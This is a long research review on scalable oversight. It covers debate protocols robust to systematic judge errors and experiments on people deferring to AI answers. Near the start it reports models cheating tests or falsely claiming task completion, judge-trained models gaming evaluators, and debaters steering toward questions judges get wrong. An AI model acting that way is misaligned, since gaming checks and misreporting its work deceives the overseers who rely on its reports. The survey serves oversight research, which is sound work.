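Their point about errors that slip past reviewers applies in a weak sense to all reviewed work, since reviewers reject the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. Wang's results support the stronger claim that training makes such errors more common, but only for small models and judge models. For leading models, Bowkis and colleagues cite cruder behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Both models have since had successors. Their developers caught this behaviour, so it is better evidence that the models tend to aim for the appearance of success than that they make errors nobody can see.

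AI agents may also make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. A research agent might put a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Other unfamiliar mistakes are easy to notice. Models that Kenton and colleagues trained against a judge model learned to write lines such as "The judge is convinced", which a human reader would find very odd. Some mistakes are also familiar, such as Wang's wrong sum, which is the sort of slip a schoolchild makes. The claim about strange mistakes is therefore plausible for some errors, but the wider argument does not depend on it, because familiar mistakes can also get past reviewers.

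The step about correlated evidence is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Ten papers might each find evidence that a model is not scheming, while all relying on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. In this example, the initial chance of scheming is 50%, and each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is not scheming and a 30% chance if it is. Ten reassuring papers, treated as independent, reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten papers then leave the chance of scheming at about 1 in 11, and ten more like them would hardly change it, even if every paper reported its own findings correctly.

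People share assumptions too, as physicists did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because the agents share weights, training methods and data. This seems likely, although they do not measure how much more correlated it is. An agent could select a few crucial papers so that people have less evidence to combine, but the estimate would then depend on the agent's choice. The paper also suggests diagrams showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others. UK AISI treats the independence of evidence as an open research problem.

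Better judges would help with all of this. Bowkis and colleagues recommend selecting and training judges carefully, requiring agents to point out their important decisions, and having experts deliberate in a structured way. They doubt that these measures will be enough. They also note that current oversight protocols assume a person can judge each small part of a problem correctly.

### When the judge is wrong in unknown places

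This assumption also appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an earlier paper by Buhl, Pfau, Irving and Benjamin Hilton. The paper outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its example is an AI, not far above human ability, that does safety research inside a company. The argument is that doing well in debate goes with being honest. It also needs some guarantee that the debaters explored their possible strategies in training instead of avoiding some of them. Finally, the company must be able to tolerate a small number of mistakes, so that continued training can correct them. If judges err systematically, doing well in debate no longer implies honesty, and the mistakes may not stay few.

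A single error by the judge can do a lot of harm in a debate because the judge checks so little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly, and proves that this number can be very small even for complex problems. Developers could therefore have a team of specialists spend a day on each question that reaches a person. But with so few answers, there are few others to make up for a wrong one. If a verdict needs ten correct answers and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one is wrong.

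Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to design a debate that could withstand such errors. He starts with an ideal procedure that consults people at many points and would give a safe answer if they made no systematic errors. One can picture a tree that splits the tenant's problem into smaller and smaller questions until each branch ends in one that a person can answer. Running the whole procedure would take too long, so debate is a way of reaching the same answer while following only a few branches. Irving represents the people as a function

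$$H : X \to \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over answers. People may answer the same question differently on different days, and asking several times deals with that noise. Asking again does not help when the most likely answer is itself wrong.

He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$:

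$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H \text{ is wrong on } x\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The assumption covers errors when nobody knows which questions they affect. Developers would have to deal with known errors separately, for example by no longer asking people those questions.

### Letting one debater overwrite answers

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set containing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$. Whenever the debate puts one of the chosen questions to a person, he may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

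Letting a debater change people's answers protects against false statements. If the ideal procedure would reject Alice's statement when people answer correctly, she can win only by reaching questions that they get wrong. By assumption, those questions make up at most $\varepsilon$ of the total, so Bob can choose all of them and put in the correct answers. The debate then proceeds as if people never erred, so Alice loses.

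When the statement is true, Bob will use the same power to sabotage it. Suppose the allowance is 1% and Alice's whole case depends on one kind of question that makes up 0.4% of $\mu$. Bob can overwrite those answers and win. But if she has three independent arguments, about the contract, the landlord's emails and the legal grounds for eviction, each sufficient by itself and each depending on a different 0.4%, Bob would need to overwrite 1.2% to defeat them all. Irving concludes that, with unlimited debaters, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that survives an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. The protocol therefore rejects true statements that lack such an argument in order to keep out false ones.

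A real debater in Bob's position cannot examine every possible set of questions, and Irving expects that such a debater could protect only against sets of errors that he can describe efficiently. Bob also has to know the correct answers. If he learned the law from the same outdated guides as the judge, he may make the same mistake and fail to correct it.

Theoretical work on debate has a related requirement called stability, which roughly means that small changes in the inputs should not drastically change the results. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that debaters can break down in a sufficiently stable way. It presents a protocol and proves that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can outperform it on these problems. Mathematics cannot establish whether real questions break down this way, and UK AISI has asked researchers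 to test this by making small changes to debates with human participants.

### The version with a saved copy

Bob's set has to cover every question that might come up, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving's solution comes from cross-examination, a technique that Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020 to stop debaters from winning with ambiguous language. It allows a debate to consult a saved copy of a debater. Irving calls the copy of Bob "Cliff", and the protocol works as follows:

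1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The system saves a copy of Bob in his current state. Cliff can now say, for any question, whether he would reject the human answer. The system resets him to the same state after each reply.
3. The system draws questions from $\mu$, puts them to Cliff, and checks that he does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they put a question to a person, Bob may set the answer if Cliff rejects that question.

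The resets prevent Cliff from keeping track of the debate and saving his rejections for the questions that turn out to matter. Alice and Bob know what he will do, so Alice can look for an argument that avoids the questions he rejects. The check in step 3 requires no human judgement and is quite accurate. If the limit is 1% and Cliff rejects 2%, a sample of 1,000 questions would contain ten or fewer rejections only about once in a hundred attempts.

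The difficulty is that Cliff has to work out before the debate which answers to reject. Irving considers building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the protocol cannot simply give each branch its own share of the allowance.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

The protocol also has to specify $\mu$. A housing adviser might answer 1,000 ordinary tenancy questions and get ten wrong, an error rate of 1%. All ten are about spoken promises that landlords made before the rules changed. Debaters then learn in training that dishonest arguments succeed more often when the debate ends in a question about such a promise. Eventually 60% of the questions that reach the adviser are of this kind, and the adviser's error rate rises to 60%, even though the adviser answers each kind of question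 as well as before.

Irving calls the mix of questions that people normally receive the natural distribution, and the mix that trained debaters produce the induced distribution. If training makes each kind of question at most $C$ times as common, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can rise to at most $C\varepsilon$. In the adviser's case $C$ is 60, and the error rate rises from 1% to the maximum of 60%. An excellent score on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

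If Bob's allowance is 1% of the natural distribution, it covers all the questions about old promises, so he can correct every mistake, even though mistakes now affect 60% of the answers in the debate. The rule then works as intended, provided that developers know the natural distribution well enough to sample from it. They may not, because nobody keeps a complete record of what people ask housing advisers.

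The induced distribution is easier to know because developers can observe the trained debaters. But the adviser is wrong on 60% of it, not the assumed 1%, so a 1% allowance lets Bob correct only one mistake in sixty. Raising the allowance to 60% would let him overwrite most of an honest opponent's evidence. The induced distribution also changes as training continues, so an error rate measured with earlier debaters may be too low.

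The same distinction limits what we can learn about judges from experiments. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued fixed statements the experimenters had assigned, so the results describe average performance. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that worst-case robustness is crucial, which means considering any claim a hostile debater could steer the judge towards.

### Wei Dai's objections

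In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no ground truth to compare people's answers with.

Irving gave two replies. A larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and if developers also know $\mu$, they can learn something about $\varepsilon$ by comparing these answers with the usual ones. The comparison reveals only the errors that the team corrects. If the adviser gets 13 questions in 1,000 wrong, and the team corrects eight but makes the same mistake on the other five, the comparison suggests an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 1.3%.

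Irving also suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the AI stops making useful progress on a task, and then lowering it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing" but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. The resulting $\varepsilon$ would be roughly the largest that still allows useful progress, which may give less protection than the judge's errors require.

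Dai's other objection was an analogy in which a halting oracle replaces the person. This is an imaginary device that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice correctly claims that a particular program stops but cannot prove it without the oracle. Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to that program, because those answers concern only a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Alice loses even though the oracle never errs. Dai asked whether Bob can choose which answers to overwrite after seeing the question. Irving's reply did not address the analogy, but Bob apparently can in the version with Cliff, where the debaters receive the question before the system makes the copy.

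How much this matters depends on how many separate lines of evidence a question has. In the analogy, Alice has only a few answers from the oracle, whereas a legal question may be argued from a statute, official guidance and earlier cases. But questions about pets in rented homes may together make up less than 1% of what people ordinarily ask, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them. Developers could narrow $\mu$ to housing law, so that a 1% allowance covers fewer questions. The judge would then have to be right on 99% of that narrower set. The example of the housing adviser shows that an overall error rate can hide a topic on which someone is always wrong.

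Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under stress, and manipulation can push those mistakes in a predictable direction. Irving's function can accommodate this if $X$ includes the wording of each question and everything the judge has just read. But the natural distribution would then contain almost no messages like those a highly persuasive AI would write. Bob could therefore reject the answers to all such messages, including the answers an honest Alice needs, without using much of his allowance.

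## How people check an answer they cannot verify

Irving's protocol treats a person as a function that receives a question and returns an answer. To estimate how often that answer is wrong, and on which questions, researchers have to study how the person reaches it. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people questions from fields they mostly did not know, together with an AI's answers. One question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. The two options differed only in that one used *klaku* and the other *krixa*. The AI explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and chose the translation with *klaku*.

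Someone judging this answer might know a little Lojban. They might look for support, for example in an online dictionary. They might go by surface cues, features a reader can notice without understanding the subject, such as an answer's length, its confident tone or the number of sources it cites. Or they might defer, accepting the answer because the AI is usually right.

Most people probably mix these approaches, and a search can easily turn into deference. With a dictionary, a person can quickly settle the Lojban question by looking up the two words that differ. Someone who instead looks up the phrase for "at the funeral" may find that the AI translated it correctly. Both options contain that phrase, so this doesn't help them choose, but it can still make the AI seem more trustworthy.

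### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Two biases could distort such a search. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes, whatever the source of the belief.

Two raters might both approve ChatGPT's advice that a landlord's spoken consent to a dog may count, even though each has a copy of the contract, which requires changes to be in writing. The first rater has no opinion about spoken promises. She accepts the advice and passes over the clause because a computer produced the answer. She would have stopped at the clause if a neighbour had told her the same thing, so her error is automation bias. The second rater has always believed that spoken promises should be binding. He searches for cases in which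 spoken consent was binding, finds two, and dismisses the clause as a formality. He would have done this whoever gave the advice, so his error is confirmation bias.

The two biases can also work in sequence, when trust in the AI gives a person a belief that they then try to confirm. Leaning towards an AI that is usually right is neither bias. If the AI is right three times out of four, a person who knows nothing else should give its answer a 75% chance of being right. The bias is in how they then treat evidence against that answer.

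### Length and citations

People seem to take length as a sign of quality. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Citations appear to have a similar effect. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems that search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (Bradley–Terry coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and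 voters may have preferred the answers with irrelevant citations for other reasons. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who scored AI answers over three rounds also valued the number of references regardless of their credibility. They had detailed criteria but tended to reduce them to a few general impressions.

Researchers judging scientific answers behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with more citations than its rival was slightly less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference, although the researchers preferred citations spread over more sources. Length had no significant effect. A smaller set of comparisons by people with PhDs showed the same citation preferences. Perhaps people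 rely less on surface cues when they can judge the content, but the two studies also differed in their questions and AI systems, so expertise may not be the explanation.

### Deferring on puzzles people could solve

People sometimes defer even when they could check the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right one that takes some thought. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which had secret instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

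People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Overall, people with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77% compared with 65% for people working alone.

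Averaging the two results gives about 51%, so access to the chatbot still helped slightly even though it was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, they would break even with a chatbot that was right on only 37% of puzzles. Following the chatbot was therefore reasonable on average, but it was a poor way to find its mistakes. Wharton Executive Education (2026) suggests that AI suppresses the inner signals that normally prompt people to think again. This explanation is a guess, because the reported results cover only people's answers, chatbot use and confidence.

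Haste does not fully explain why wrong AI advice lowers people's accuracy. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a second experiment in which half of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. In a third, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Both changes affected people's accuracy, but wrong advice still lowered it.

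Extra time seems to improve some judgements. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance than people in a hurry. But among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, compared with 44% for people without one. The paper reports this difference with caution because the effect was modest. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people checked factual claims, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. However, participants chose how long to take and may have spent longest on the claims they found hardest, which would hide any benefit of extra time.

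### Twenty minutes of research per question

Shaw and Nave's participants had only a chatbot and their own reasoning, but Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Specialists wrote or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting a question into a search engine.

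For each question, participants first used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Participants then moved the slider again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability.

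Half the participants also received research guidance, a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, GPT-4 suggested looking up *klaku* and *krixa* first, and also checking the phrase for "at the funeral", which both options contain.

Participants with guidance answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research, but copying GPT-4's answer every time would have been at least as accurate, with a score of 75%.

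Guidance may even have done some harm at first. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that the study ran in two waves. Among the first 67 people, those with guidance scored 72%, slightly below the 74% scored by those without it. For the other 39, the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer to 45 of the questions, and the difference disappeared. It is hard to know whether the money helped because the second wave was small.

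The researchers asked specialists to assess the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. For each question, the specialists judged at least one suggestion likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, but they judged only 39% of all the suggestions likely to do so. A person with 20 minutes could easily spend that time on the other suggestions.

### How research made wrong answers more convincing

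On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant researched a medical condition, found nothing that specifically disputed the AI, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another followed the guidance, checked whether each finding agreed with the AI's answer, and accepted the answer when they all did. A third did not understand a legal question well enough to decide, and chose the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

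The third person deferred openly, while the first two believed they had tested the answer. They treated the lack of a contradiction as support, but it justifies only a limited increase in confidence. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Finding no contradiction should then raise a person's confidence from 75% to 81%. Confidence should fall to zero for the wrong answers that research exposes, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. Recchia and colleagues' participants instead became more confident in wrong answers.

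Confirmation bias would explain this, and the researchers favour that explanation. The search results could also be the cause. If the pages that are easiest to find on a point of evidence law give the general rule but leave out the relevant exception, they would mislead an unbiased reader too, and perhaps GPT-4 made its mistake for the same reason. With only 12 wrong answers in the experiment, a few questions like this could change the result a lot. A direct test would compare people who research a question before seeing the AI's answer with people who research the same question afterwards.

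Participants still moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. By the end, the odds they gave its right answers had grown by a factor about twice as large as the odds they gave its wrong ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to reject many of the wrong answers. Guidance did not improve this, because people who had it moved towards wrong answers as much as the others did and moved less towards right ones.

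Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI held good researchers back, and they were not assigned to this group at random. The two groups could still differ in a way that matters for oversight, because people who research alone may make different mistakes from one another, which a vote could cancel, while people who see the AI's answer may mostly share its mistakes.

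The questions were chosen to be difficult, and although a few participants had some medical or legal experience, the rest were working outside their field. A surgeon judging the surgical questions might have noticed what was wrong before doing any research. The guidance was also a very simple form of help, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about stronger protocols, such as debates over several turns.

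### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported more encouraging results from an earlier experiment. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI, and the experts' answers are used only to check the results. In one task, participants answered specialised exam questions with four options. In the other, they answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which they had only five minutes to search.

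| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person talking to the AI | 75% | 77% |

People and AI together did better than either alone. Participants said it helped to ask for specific facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation and ask again to check whether the AI contradicted itself. If these techniques caused the improvement, laypeople could learn to cross-examine an AI that knows more than they do.

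The experiment was small. The researchers left out the best performer in each group, who did not need the AI's help, so each task had results from only four people. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer never would. Bowman and colleagues did not think their method was good enough for more capable systems, partly because participants sometimes confidently accepted false claims.

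Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination had helped with the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with 15% lower odds per message. On the stories, the number of messages had no significant association with being right.

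People may have talked for longer about harder questions, so longer conversations did not necessarily cause the mistakes. But the pattern fits a strategy that requires no cross-examination, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose participants knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and, without the AI, guessed the rest, which would produce their unaided score of 57%. The AI also scored 57% when asked directly. If it did equally well on the questions participants knew and the ones they didn't, this strategy would give them a score of 76%, close to the 75% they actually scored.

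This does not prove that participants used the strategy. The AI probably did worse on the questions that people found difficult, and if so, participants must have contributed something more. The strategy would also have helped little with the stories, which nobody knew beforehand, so the improvement on them needs another explanation. Participants say they asked the AI for quotations and searched the text for the terms it mentioned, which is closer to real checking.

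The strategy fails as models improve because it works only when the person knows things the AI does not. If the person knows a share $k$ of the answers, and the AI is right on a share $a$ of those same questions, the gain over using the AI alone is

$$k(1-a).$$

With $k$ at 43% and $a$ at 57%, the gain is 18 percentage points. For a model that gets 99% of those questions right, the gain is less than half a point. On all the other questions, the person accepts every mistake the AI makes, so they provide no oversight where they depend on the AI most.

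### A conversation without the advantage of knowledge

Before their main study, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online, who each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The topics were much the same as in the main study, but participants could not search the web. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 the questions beforehand, and it had answered three of each person's four correctly. Half the participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers to each question before discussing it.

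According to the longer version by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI. Afterwards, those who had not read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI alone (75%). Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the AI alone. The arguments seemed to help when the AI's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

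Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had originally got wrong. In 40 of these cases, they caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer this time. Cross-examination therefore sometimes works, but the overall results imply that participants also wrongly answered roughly 100 questions that the AI had originally got right, which more than cancelled the gain.

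Catching contradictions may also become harder. Recchia and colleagues point out that the technique would not expose a model whose deceptions or false beliefs are consistent with one another.

### Deference as the baseline to beat

These results affect how researchers should test other protocols. In ordinary consultancy, the experimenters make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. A protocol can beat that score and still be worse than having no protocol. In open consultancy, the AI chooses its own answer, so a judge who always agrees with it scores as well as the AI does. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. When they wrote, they knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten it with a leading model.

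Their baseline was also fairly easy. The term comes from Fabien Roger, who in 2024 described a version in which developers train the AI to make its chosen answer as convincing as possible. GPT-4 had no such training in this experiment. People might be even more tempted to defer to a model that had it, including on the questions the model gets wrong.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge is useful. A judge who always defers to the AI can score very well but gives developers nothing to train on, because they approve wrong answers as readily as right ones. Developers also need to know how often a judge rejects the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones.

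The balance between catching wrong answers and rejecting right ones becomes less favourable as AI improves. In the preliminary experiment, participants ended up rejecting about 38% of the AI's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, which reduced accuracy from 75% to 71%. If they did the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 80%, because there would be more right answers to reject. Sensible judges would defer more to the better AI, but would then catch fewer of its remaining errors. GPT-4's successors make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so repeating the experiment today would probably make deference look better without making people better at finding errors.

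Hiding the AI's answer from judges may not prevent deference, because they can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, has seen it be right about many other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. The researchers suggest recreating this situation in experiments by showing judges the AI's answer before the protocol begins.

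## When AI help makes human reviewers better or worse

AI help may not help people check AI answers, and wrong suggestions can make their judgements much less accurate. The research guidance that GPT-4 wrote for Recchia and colleagues' participants made no clear difference. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

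Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong advice when the person would have done better alone. The radiologists very probably over-relied, since it is hard to believe they would have misread so many mammograms without the suggestions. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice and getting the answer wrong as a result.

AI help can raise reviewers' average accuracy and still cause over-reliance. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described how an overall improvement may hide a loss in the cases where the AI is wrong. That loss may be worth accepting. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who never responded to a claim. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and correct advice improved their accuracy by more than wrong advice reduced it. But the AI was more accurate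 than unaided reviewers on every requirement they checked, so a gain over unaided reviewers does not show that reviewers with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone.

### Finding the cases where people do better

Complementarity is the case in which people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. It is possible even when the AI is better on average. Suppose an AI is right on a share $A$ of all cases, and developers hand a share $s$ of the cases to people. On those cases, people are right with frequency $h$ and the AI with frequency $a$. The combined accuracy is

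$$A + s(h - a).$$

Human reviewers help only if they are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive, and developers must be able to identify such cases without already knowing the correct answers.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this for fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, about phosphorus and nitrogen in lakes, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority label was the ground truth.

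The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people recruited online for comparison, who had no particular skill in fact-checking and worked without AI help, were individually right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix.

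To find the sentences on which the AI might do worse, Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each one. A program discarded badly formatted results, leaving about 33. The AI's verdict was the majority result, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. If the AI judges a sentence accurate in 30 of 33 runs, its confidence is 91% and the verdict stands. If it does so in only 20, its confidence is 61% and the sentence goes to people, who review everything at 62% or below.

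This rule, known as confidence-based routing, sent people 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for these sentences raised overall accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. If developers had chosen 280 sentences at random, people would probably have done worse than the AI on them, and overall accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%.

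| | 280 doubtful sentences | Other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | about 92.4% | 87.7% |
| People take the doubtful ones, without help | 71.3% | about 92.4% | 89.3% |
| People take the doubtful ones, with AI evidence | 84.5% | about 92.4% | 91.3% |

The number of wrong verdicts falls from about 236 to 205, and then to 167 when people also see evidence the AI found. But nobody reviews the sentences on which the AI was confident, and these contain about 125 of its mistakes. Even perfect reviewers of the 280 sentences that people did review could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

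Confidence here measures only how consistent the AI's answers are across runs. It was a good guide to accuracy in this experiment, but an AI that makes the same mistake in every run will get a high confidence score, as will one that deliberately gives the same false answer each time. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

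### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the AI's report on each sentence help raters. Their sample report, on a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, lists the AI's searches, the results and the quotations it selected. Two of the quotations state that adults need 40 mg of the vitamin a day and that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. In its reasoning, the AI compares these two numbers, and its verdict is "Accurate", with 95% confidence. Another selected quotation puts the usual content of strawberries at between 5 and 50 mg, but the AI leaves this out of its reasoning. The verdict may well still be right, but a rater who sees it can easily skip that range, which a rater with only the quotations would have to think about.

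Ten groups, each of about 72 people, rated the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the report. The table shows the raters' individual accuracy or, where no percentage is given, whether they did measurably better or worse than the group without help.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
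|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | better | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict | better | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse | no clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse | 69.8% |
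| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | worse | no clear change |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

Quotations with search results were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, they were right only about 45% of the time, a figure inferred from their overall score of 69.8%. That is about 16 points below people with no help, and it nearly cancelled out the gain.

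A likely reason is that the AI can find useful pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Quotations give reviewers the useful evidence without the AI's verdict, which was wrong for about 40% of these sentences because the routing rule had selected the ones where the AI was uncertain. The verdict would mislead reviewers much less often on sentences where the AI is confident, so the best form of help depends on which cases they are given.

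Ease of checking may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. Quotations with links are easy to check, but they did not simply save work for Jain and colleagues' raters, who spent longer on each sentence with every form of help than without it. Some may have spent the extra time reading the linked pages.

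The statistical evidence for quotations is moderate ($p = 0.023$), and with nine forms of help tested, one may reach that level by chance. Offering to double raters' hourly pay for 80% accuracy made little difference. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also tested help on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers. This raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right, but by only 5 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The 61% is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because people without help did no better on those questions, so many participants would probably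 have got them wrong anyway.

### How practice changed the result

The highest accuracy, 91.3%, came from a further experiment with quotations and search results. To get more votes per sentence, Jain and colleagues invited everyone who had taken part before. Individually, these raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences. Their majority vote was right on 84.5%, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and this improvement of 24 points added 3.5 points to overall accuracy.

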